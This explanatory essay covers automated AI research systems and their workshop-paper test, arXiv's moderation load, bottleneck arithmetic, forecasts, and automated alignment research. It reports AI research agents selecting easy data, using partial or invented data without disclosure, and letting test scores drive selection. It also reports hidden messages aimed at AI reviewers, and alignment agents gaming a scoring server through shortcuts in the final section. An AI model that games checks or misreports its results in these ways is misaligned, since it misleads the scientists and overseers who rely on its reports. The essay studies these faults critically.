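The biologist's simulation of a drying pot runs entirely on a computer, so she could hand the whole project to an agent. She could give it a topic in the evening and have a finished paper by morning, with a question, a program, results, graphs and references, but she would then have to decide whether to believe it.

AI systems can complete small studies, and in 2025 one of their papers scored well enough to pass review at a workshop. But when outsiders examined two such systems, they found choices that can inflate results, and the papers did not always mention them. These faults are much easier to find in a system's logs and code than in its paper. New papers are also arriving faster than people can check them.

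### From an idea to a reviewed paper

The best-known system of this kind is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. The first version, from 2024, needed people to write some starting code for each topic. The version in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* can write its own, and it completes a study in anywhere from a few hours to a little over 15 hours.

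A user names an area of machine learning, and a language model writes a batch of proposals, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The system searches an academic database and discards proposals too similar to published work.

The system then gets a basic version of the experiment working, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and removes parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. At each stage it explores a branching tree of attempts. A model writes a program and the system runs it. If the program crashes, the system records the error and may try to fix the program later. If the program works, a model that can read images checks the graphs for faults such as missing labels. The system builds on the most promising attempts and repeats some experiments with different random starting conditions to measure how much results vary by chance.

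Next, a model turns the notes and graphs into a conference paper, searching for references as it goes. Finally, an Automated Reviewer, also a language model, writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

The developers tested this reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. On papers too recent for the model to have seen the decisions, its average accuracy across accepted and rejected papers was 66%. Human reviewers had scored the same in an earlier experiment at another conference, but the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for the humans.

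This lenient judge rates The AI Scientist's papers higher when the system uses newer models and more computing power. Such improvement is plausible, since the first version's papers were weak. In an independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), the system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers the system had written.

### The workshop test

With the organisers' permission, the developers submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR in 2025. Workshops take more preliminary work than the main conference, and this one, which focused on negative results, accepted 70% of submissions. The reviewers of its 43 papers knew that some were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The developers withdrew the successful paper, as they had planned, because researchers had not yet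 agreed on rules for publishing such work.

People did much of the selecting. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system proposed about 40 ideas, half of them after the team changed the instructions to encourage more practical topics. The team chose three ideas, had the system carry out each one several times, and submitted the best paper on each. Nobody edited the papers or the code. The test shows that the system can produce a paper that passes review, but because of the selection, we can't tell how often it does.

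The accepted paper was about helping neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as new arithmetic expressions. The system's idea was to penalise a network when its internal representation changed sharply from one symbol to the next. This didn't help much and sometimes made learning harder. The reviewers liked the clear account of a failure but wanted a better explanation of why anyone would expect the method to work.

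When the developers examined the code, they found that about 57% of the training data and test data overlapped. The overlap is not mentioned in either of the two reviews they published. A network can answer a familiar expression from memory, so the test partly measured memorization. If the penalty helped only with unfamiliar expressions, the overlap would have hidden some of the benefit. The developers still considered the paper a borderline accept for the workshop, but they judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

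Later systems have met a higher standard with more human help. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports that a leading conference on language processing accepted a paper from a system called Zochi for its main programme. Human experts had to approve Zochi's work before the experiments, before the writing and at the end. Another system, NovelSeek, covers 12 kinds of research task, including predicting the yields of chemical reactions. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists newer systems, including EvoScientist, a group of agents designed to evolve, and ScientistOne, which relies on a "chain of evidence". Such a chain could be valuable because a finished paper is a poor record of how a system got its results.

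### Four hidden failures

Luo and colleagues tested the second version of The AI Scientist and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory, for four faults that can make results look better than they are. They invented a puzzle that could not have been in the models' training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". For example, the rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method for predicting the answers.

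A researcher can make a method look good by testing it on easy data. To see whether the systems would do this, the team gave them a list of 20 sets of puzzles, with meaningless names and in random order, and asked them to choose four. The list included the best earlier score on each set, which was higher for the easier ones. The AI Scientist made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the team left out the scores. Agent Laboratory chose the first four sets on the list in 82% of runs, regardless of difficulty.

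The second fault is data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training, as in the workshop paper. The team secretly made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong, so a method that had not seen the test answers could score at most about 80% or 70%. Neither system looked at the test answers. But in 5 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist used only part of the data it had been given or made up its own, and in four of those runs it reported scores of 97–100%. Its papers sometimes did not mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in 2 of 20 runs and did not disclose it in either.

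A system could also calculate two scores and report only the higher one. To test for this, the team supplied two equally reasonable scores, one giving extra weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They then corrupted the test answers so that one score or the other would drop. Neither system favoured the higher score, but their choices were arbitrary. When the shape score came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, even when it was lower. The AI Scientist reported neither score in 16 of 40 runs and used other measures instead.

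The clearest fault was the last, reporting only good results. Suppose a system develops ten methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on 1,000 puzzles. Luck alone will raise the best score to about 72%. If the system reports only that score, readers see an improvement that doesn't exist. Researchers avoid this by choosing between methods on separate validation data and using the test data once, at the end.

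To check for this fault, the team gave each system five candidate studies, ranked in the same order on every measure, and recorded which one it selected. They then reversed the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same way as before.

| Candidate selected | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, test scores reversed |
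|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Test scores clearly influenced both systems, though the experiment does not measure how much this inflates the results in their papers. The part of the system that makes the selection should never have seen the test scores, even though it is reasonable to be wary of a method that does well in validation and badly on the test. A developer could fix this by hiding the scores, but a more capable model would not fix it by itself.

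### Logs and code

Luo and colleagues also asked how easily a reader could detect these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it, and had a language model judge which ones did. The model was right 51% of the time (about chance) with only the paper, and 74% of the time with the code and the logs, which record each step the system took. Detection of data leakage improved the most, from 46% to 80%, probably because the code shows which data the program used.

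The team inserted some of the faults by hand, and these may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The model also wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects, even when it had the logs and code. Still, the gain is large and supports the team's recommendation that journals and conferences require logs and code with any study an AI carries out.

### How one wrong result spreads

Suppose a bug in the biologist's simulation makes small pots dry out too slowly, and the agent's paper concludes that closing the leaf pores a day early doubles survival. A second agent uses that figure in a study of crop breeding, and a third includes it in a review. Neither reruns the simulation. Later, a literature search finds a dozen papers that support the figure, and an agent that counts papers will treat them as independent evidence, although they all rely on the same faulty simulation.

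Scientists often discover that a result is wrong when they try to build on it and fail. Selective reporting weakens this safeguard. If AI agents test twenty extensions of a false finding and write up only the one that by chance seems to work, the false finding looks better supported than before.

Jeff Clune, one of The AI Scientist's developers, hopes to create communities of AI agents in which each discovery builds on earlier ones, according to UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026). An early mistake could spread widely in such a community. The agents might also correct mistakes faster than people do, if some of them were assigned to repeat earlier work. But copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so it would be safer to have a different model check the results, or to test them on real plants.

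### More papers than people can check

Checking papers is already a problem at arXiv, the largest server for preprints, which are papers that researchers share before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen each submission. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The monthly number roughly doubled over eight years, then doubled again in two. If a moderator spends ten minutes on each paper, arXiv would need about 20 more people working full-time to screen the increase since 2024.

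Some of the growth is good, because AI helps researchers finish real work sooner. But arXiv is also receiving more papers with very little content, and more that split one study into several papers. Gault (2026) reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

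On October 1, 2026, arXiv introduced what it called a stopgap, limiting each person to two submissions a month and three active at once. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A per-person limit cannot stop growth that comes from more people submitting, though one month is too short to judge the policy.

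Avasthi (2026), a scientist who supports AI-assisted research, objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. The cap on submissions does disadvantage laboratories that produce more good work, especially since rejected papers count towards it. But moderators' time would still be limited without a cap, and the most prolific submitters would use more of it.

arXiv also holds people responsible for what AI writes. Under a policy it clarified in May, all of a paper's listed authors face penalties if it contains unmistakable signs that nobody checked the AI's text, such as invented references or a leftover comment from the model, Economist Writing Every Day reports. The penalty is a one-year ban, according to Gault.

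This rule catches carelessness, but the overlap in the workshop paper would have left no such sign, and somebody had to open the code to find it. An author who submits an agent's study should at least know which data the agent used and how many attempts it discarded, because otherwise the author is taking responsibility for work that nobody has checked.

### Human faults, logs and automated checks

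Human researchers also leave out failed experiments, and peer review is unreliable. In 2021, a major conference sent some papers to two committees, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Luo and colleagues did not test human researchers on their puzzles, so their study cannot show that AI systems are worse than people.

But scientists who discard nineteen failed comparisons know they did so, whereas someone who receives a finished paper from an agent may not know that the agent did. A flaw in a popular research system also spreads further than one laboratory's bad habit, because it affects every study the system produces. And even if AI makes errors at the same rate as people, ten times as many papers will contain ten times as many errors.

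A more promising reply is that agents can log everything they do, which no human scientist does. The jump from 51% to 74% shows that logs help. But a log covers only one run. A researcher could have an agent do a study twenty times and submit only the best paper, along with its accurate log. To prevent this, journals would need a record of every run from someone other than the author, such as the company that provides the model.

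Automated checks can also scale with the number of papers, and they work best on narrow questions. A short program could have found the overlap in the workshop paper. Other programs can confirm that references exist, rerun an analysis or verify a proof.

Judging a whole paper is much harder to automate. Suppose 1,000 papers arrive and 100 deserve acceptance. At the error rates in the ICLR test, the Automated Reviewer would accept 83 of the good papers and 468 of the bad ones. Human reviewers, at their own error rates, would accept 48 good papers and 153 bad ones. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues from its own experiments that today's AI systems should not write reviews. Luo and colleagues note that some researchers have already hidden messages in their papers to sway AI reviewers. A research system trained to get high scores from an automated reviewer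 might learn similar tricks, a form of reward hacking.

Automated checks are more useful for deciding what people should read first. If one project in ten has a particular fault, the model that read logs and code would flag about 348 of 1,000 projects. Only 78 of those would have the fault, but by reading just the flagged projects, about a third of the total, reviewers would find most of the 100 faulty ones.

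### Correct results that nobody understands

Computer-checked proofs largely solve the problem of soundness in mathematics, yet many mathematicians are unhappy with how AI companies are using them. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

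Until recently, solving a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight, because people had to develop new ideas to do it. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas and connecting them to earlier work, until students could learn them from a textbook. An AI company can now announce a solution and move on to the next problem before anyone has done this work. The medallists add that rushed announcements often fail to credit earlier work, and that students develop their skills by working on problems.

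In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. Nguyen cites the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to thousands of pages and that no one person can fully absorb. An AI's proof may take many mathematicians to interpret, as that one did.

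Nguyen is right that mathematicians can study a proof whoever wrote it, and a correct proof at least shows them which approach works. The medallists worry more about whether anyone will do this slow work if companies and universities reward only the solution. The same could happen in biology. An agent might learn to predict exactly how many tomato seedlings will survive at any dose of salt, without the biologist finding out whether leaf pores play a part. She could use the predictions in her greenhouse, but she would have little idea whether they applied to peppers.

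## Which research tasks are automated first, and why?

The biologist now has an AI agent search the literature and write her code and first drafts. She still repots the seedlings and decides what to study next herself.

AI automates a research task early when a computer can check the result, feedback is quick and takes few resources, the work is digital, there are many examples to learn from, and mistakes do little harm. Writing code has nearly all of these features, while choosing a research question has almost none. The tasks that AI cannot speed up then limit the overall pace of research, which therefore depends heavily on whether models can learn research taste or do without it. Over the past two years, AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, especially in mathematics and programming.

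### Five features that predict early automation

An automatic check helps during training, because developers can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times and strengthen whatever led to correct answers. It also helps after training. If an agent solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, 60 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, which the checker can identify. Without a checker, the user has 60 answers, of which about three are right, and no way to tell which.

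Quick, cheap feedback allows more attempts. A one-minute test can run half a million times a year on a single computer, while a biologist whose greenhouse experiment takes two months can run it only six times.

Language models are suited to digital work because they act by writing text, such as commands and code. A developer can also run a thousand copies of a digital agent for the price of computing power, whereas somebody has to build, stock and repair each extra laboratory robot.

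Tasks with many examples are easier to automate because models learn from what people have written down. The internet has a lot of code, but few records of failed experiments or of why a scientist dropped one question for another. An automatic check can make up for a shortage of examples. For instance, people have written fairly few proofs in Lean, but a model can generate its own and learn from the ones that pass Lean's proof checker.

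People are less willing to delegate tasks when mistakes do more damage. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time, and each success saves an hour. If a failure wastes ten minutes, delegating saves 46 minutes on average. If a failure wastes ten hours, delegating to the same agent loses 72 minutes on average.

### The tasks compared

Economists often track automation with O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. Its entry for computer researchers is too vague to be much use here, with tasks like analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore breaks AI research into more than 60 tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one, on a 0-to-5 scale like Anthropic's.

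The table below covers science more broadly. Its ratings are rough judgements and use three levels. In "largely automated" tasks, AI can do most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises. In "partly automated" tasks, AI does large pieces and a person puts them together. In tasks "led by people", AI may help, but people do most of the work or make the main decisions.

| Task | A computer can check it | Quick, cheap feedback | Digital | Many examples | Mistakes cost little | State in late 2026 |
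|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Largely automated |
| Writing and fixing code | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Largely automated |
| Running experiments on a computer | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Largely automated |
| Searching and screening papers | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Largely automated |
| Extracting data from papers | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Largely automated |
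| Analysing data | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly automated |
| Tuning a laboratory recipe towards a set goal | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly automated |
| Writing up a study | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly automated |
| Proposing hypotheses | No | No | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Partly automated |
| Designing experiments | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Led by people |
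| Reviewing papers | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Led by people |
| Judging what a result means | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Led by people |
| Laboratory work by hand | Partly | No | No | No | No | Led by people |
| Choosing the next question | No | No | Yes | No | No | Led by people |

Tasks tend to be automated first when their results can be checked automatically. Whether a task is digital is a much weaker guide, because most of the tasks that people still lead are digital. AI does a lot of the work of proposing hypotheses, even though nobody can check a hypothesis quickly. A bad hypothesis wastes almost no time or money until someone tests it, so scientists can ask for many and ignore most of them.

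So far, research tasks have been automated in roughly the order AI researchers expected. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed researchers who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and who expected coding to come first. Two years later, OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort the text its agents produced for researchers. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown notably by August. High-level planning was still a tiny share. That share probably understates AI's influence on plans, because a decision takes much less text than a program. But other evidence fits the same order. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, and attendance has fallen so far that one team stopped holding them.

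The five features do not explain everything. OpenAI's agents do badly at writing code to serve finished models, although that work has most of these features. Money also affects which tasks are automated first. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that the leading AI companies are all trying to automate AI research first, and that nearly all the competent agents by then were coding agents. If that is right, a task in AI research that has not been automated is probably hard, since rich companies are working on it, while a task in plant science may only be neglected.

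We may also be seeing progress mainly where it is easy to measure. Epoch AI points out that the benchmarks used to estimate time horizons leave out much of a researcher's job, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. AI could be improving at such work without anyone noticing. I doubt this explains the whole pattern, because the pattern also appears in OpenAI's records of everyday use.

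### Mathematics, machine learning and biology

In mathematics, a computer can confirm that a proof is correct before any person understands it. AI has therefore taken over some of the hardest work in the field, while people still choose most of the problems and explain why the answers matter. In machine learning, agents are better at running experiments than at choosing them. Biology is closer to the reverse, since models generate dozens of hypotheses, but most experiments require manual lab work and time for cells to grow.

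In one materials science project, software finds candidate materials much faster than chemists can test them. *Agentic Discovery* (Pauloski, Chard and Foster, 2025) describes MOFA, a program that looks for porous materials to capture carbon dioxide. An AI model generates building blocks, and simulations test the structures they would form. MOFA can identify thousands of stable candidates an hour, but chemists still have to make and measure them. At one a day, a chemist would need nearly three years to test 1,000.

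Pauloski and colleagues also blame delays between stages, because results sit idle until a person reads them and decides what to do next. They propose agents that pass results directly from literature to simulation to laboratory and back. This would help most in fields where the stages are already fast. For the biologist, it might save a few days in a two-month experiment.

Some machine learning experiments are slow too. Researchers can test an idea on a small model in an hour, but they can't be sure it works at full size without an expensive training run that may last weeks. Like biologists, they get few attempts at that scale and have to choose them carefully.

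### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a study takes a researcher 100 hours, of which 80 go on coding and analysis and 20 on choosing the question and judging the result. If AI makes the 80 hours of work ten times faster, the study takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, so the whole goes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

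times faster. With *p* at 80%, a hundredfold speed-up of the coding and analysis gives 4.8, and no speed-up of that part can give more than 5, because the other 20 hours remain. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. It also means that the researcher now spends 71% of her time on choosing and judging, up from 20%.

The biologist gains much less. If her study takes 60 days in the greenhouse and 15 days of other work, and AI makes the other work ten times faster, the total falls from 75 days to 61.5, a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

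These calculations assume that people keep working the same way. If the researcher started her next study while agents worked on the last one, she would finish a study every 20 hours instead of every 28, which would bring her to the limit of a factor of 5. But if checking the agents' work added ten hours to each study, she would finish one every 30 hours and gain only a factor of 3.3. Anthropic has had this problem with code review. A newer problem there is that staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

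To get past the limit, she has to reduce the 20 hours. She might have agents run all four possible analyses instead of deliberating over which one to run. If this cuts her own time to five hours a study, the limit rises from 5 to 20, but each study may be less well chosen.

Computing power is another limit in AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

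progress in software ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Ten times as much labour then gives about 3.5 times the progress, and ten times as much of both gives ten times the progress. Unlike Amdahl's law, this formula has no ceiling, because it assumes that extra thought can always get more out of each experiment. With a thousand times the labour and the same computers, progress would be 45 times faster. The assumption seems doubtful at such extremes, but it is reasonable for smaller changes.

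Estimates vary widely for how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times as fast, and says that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight times. Anthropic's estimate was roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which might mean 40 times as fast. Today's productivity gains would do little to the pace of progress by Anthropic's estimate, but AI companies may already be close to doubling it by Redwood Research's.

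METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but this does not settle the question because labour was not the only thing that changed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments, which is what Tadepalli's argument concerns. AI's contribution is substantial on either account, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

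OpenAI's researchers seem to regard computing power as scarcer than staff. In a survey reported by EconoTimes, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents, but only 30% of its computing power.

### The dispute over research taste

People disagree about whether choosing research questions will remain a human task. If it does, it will take up more and more of researchers' time and determine how fast research progresses.

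Some researchers think people will keep an advantage. Pauloski and colleagues expect scientists to hand over running experiments but continue to set long-term objectives and validate findings. Anthropic doubts that progress will stall, but concedes that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one might require a new kind of model rather than more data and computing power. People still have an advantage for now. Globaia reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers there see "signs of life".

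Anthropic thinks it more likely that taste is another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny or working out what another person believes. Claude's rising win rate against researchers who had taken a wrong turn fits this view. But the comparison with jokes is weaker than it looks, because anyone can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke is right, while it may take years to find out whether a research question was a good choice. Taste in machine learning should be easier to learn than taste in biology, because most experiments finish sooner and AI companies have detailed records of what their researchers tried and how it turned out.

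A different argument is that research may not need much taste if AI agents can run many more trials than people. Anthropic says that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Suppose an experienced researcher's ideas work 20% of the time and an agent's work 2% of the time. The agent will find as many good ideas if it tests ten times as many.

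Testing so many poor ideas produces false alarms. Of 1,000 ideas from the agent, 20 are good. If a test detects 80% of the good ideas and wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones, 16 good ideas and 49 bad ones pass. Repeating the test on those 65 leaves about 13 good ideas and two or three bad ones, so a second round largely solves the problem. But this works only if the test measures what the researcher cares about. A method that raises a small model's score may do nothing for a large one, and repeating the test on small models would not reveal this.

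Running many quick trials can probably replace much of the taste that everyday machine learning research requires, and models are learning some of the rest. The case for a lasting human advantage is stronger where each trial takes months, as in greenhouse experiments, or where people don't agree on how to measure success, as in deciding which mathematics is worth understanding.

### Forecasts and their record

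OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would advance AI under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet this goal while people still set the priorities. The company says it met its previous goal, an AI research intern, on time. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". Some commentators expect it sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong.

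Forecasters sometimes expect small, dull tasks to be automated surprisingly late. A researcher at Epoch AI tried to have an agent move an article from Google Docs to two websites, and the agent handled the footnotes badly. He put the chance that AI could do the whole job at 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by mid-2028.

Past forecasts give some idea of how far to trust these. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

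| Subject | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
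| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

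Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress sped up in 2024, and he expected it to slow partway back to the older trend. He also misread low scores. When a model improves by a steady factor, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be only a few doublings from a high score.

Forecasters have made their largest errors on tasks that a computer can check. Those who expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now have been right. Todd's results are therefore a good reason to expect surprises in mathematics and programming, but a weaker reason to expect them in greenhouse experiments.

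Leaders of AI companies erred slightly in the other direction, by expecting progress too soon. Todd says that someone who assumed their predictions for the next six months would come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one success among five predictions, but it picks the most prominent claims, which are a poor sample. One of the misses it lists is the prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, so the forecast was not far off at that company.

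Under Todd's rule, a prediction may take up to three times as long to come true as its author said. In September 2026, OpenAI's automated researcher was 18 months away on the company's schedule, so the rule would put its arrival between March 2028 and March 2031. However, the rule is based on much shorter-term forecasts, and Todd found that most people who expected slower progress than AI developers did were further off than the developers.

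## Can AI do alignment research?

An automated AI researcher would probably shorten the time between models. Suppose a company releases a stronger model every twelve months, and its safety team needs ten months to find and fix a model's worst faults. If automation cuts the gap between releases to four months, the company will release two more models before the team has finished with the first. To keep up, the team would need AI to speed up the safety work too.

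AI agents can already do one kind of alignment research. When people supply a good way to measure a known fault in a model, such as lying under pressure, agents can cheaply find training methods that reduce it, with little guidance. But they sometimes cheat, their methods do not always work on other models, and nobody has shown that agents can decide what is worth measuring.

### The plan to automate alignment

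Jan Leike has argued since 2022 that people could build an AI system that is about as good at alignment research as human experts, and that they trust to do it honestly, rather than work out by themselves how to align systems much smarter than they are. Copies of that system could then work out how to align a more capable one. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that automation is appealing because making very capable AI safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, which may have to happen very fast, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

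OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far and set a four-year deadline. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, and Leike moved to Anthropic, which has since published two experiments that test parts of the plan.

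A system that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too, since both involve a lot of writing code, training models and reading results. Leike replies that companies will automate capabilities research anyway. He seems to be right about that, since they have clearly started, but alignment research may still benefit less from automation than capabilities research.

### Weak teachers and strong students

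Models learn partly from human ratings of their answers. This works badly if the rater can't tell a good answer from a bad one, for example when a model writes a million lines of complicated code. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying this problem with two AI models. A small, weak model takes the place of the human and labels a set of examples, some of them wrongly. A larger model then trains on those labels.

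The larger model might simply learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. But if it already knows a lot about the subject, even faulty labels may be enough to show it what the task is, and it can then do better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues measure this with the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student gets 65% after learning from the teacher, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's score.

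In 2023, researchers trained GPT-4 on language tasks using answers from a much weaker model, at the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between this weak teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also encouraged it to make confident predictions. These methods worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

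People may also make different mistakes from those a small model makes. A future system will probably have detailed knowledge of how humans think, so human errors might be easier for it to imitate than the weak teacher's errors were for GPT-4. Success on this problem would therefore be encouraging, but it would not show that people can supervise a system smarter than they are.

### Nine agents and one score

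Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision. These agents, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), had to find a way for a weak model to teach a strong model eight times its size to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Each agent had its own workspace, a shared forum where it could post results, and access to a server that scored its attempts.

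Two members of the team first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, so the student did almost as well as it would have with correct labels. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The agents had some advantages over the humans. They worked about seven times as many hours as the two humans, assuming the humans worked eight hours a day for seven days (112 hours in total). The agents could also invent new methods, while the humans were tuning existing ones. And the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so their best score partly reflects luck. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.), the full report on the experiment, acknowledges that unlimited attempts in effect turned the test data into validation data.

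Still, luck is unlikely to explain most of a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, and some of the agents' ideas make good sense. One method, which reached 0.75, compares the teacher's labels with the student's internal representations of the examples. If the student represents twenty examples as similar and the teacher gives nineteen of them the same label, the twentieth label is suspect. The method scores every example on this and three related signals, then trains the student only on the higher-scoring half.

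Anthropic gave each agent a different starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets, but left the details to the agent. Agents without a starting point soon settled on similar ideas and achieved almost three times the human score, compared with over four times for agents that had one. The agents did worse with a fixed workflow, because it made them run full experiments before they had tested an idea on a small scale.

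### Results on other tasks and a larger model

Anthropic then tried the agents' two best methods on new data, where the student had to judge whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's abilities before training, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

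The agents' work did not carry over to a production model. Wen and colleagues took a method that had reached 0.78 in the original experiment and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The score rose by half a point, which chance could easily explain. The method uses the student's preferences to correct the teacher's labels, and on Anthropic's data those preferences were too weak to be useful.

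The team tested only one method and one simple way of reading the model's preferences, so a better attempt might succeed. But the failure fits a pattern Wen and colleagues saw elsewhere, where agents tend to exploit quirks of the data and models they work with. A developer could reduce this by having agents search on several datasets at once and by keeping others hidden until the end.

### How the agents gamed the score

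The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. In the coding task, agents wrote tests for the programs and ran them to see which worked. These shortcuts don't help explain how a weak supervisor can teach a strong student, and they would be useless on a question whose answer nobody can look up or test.

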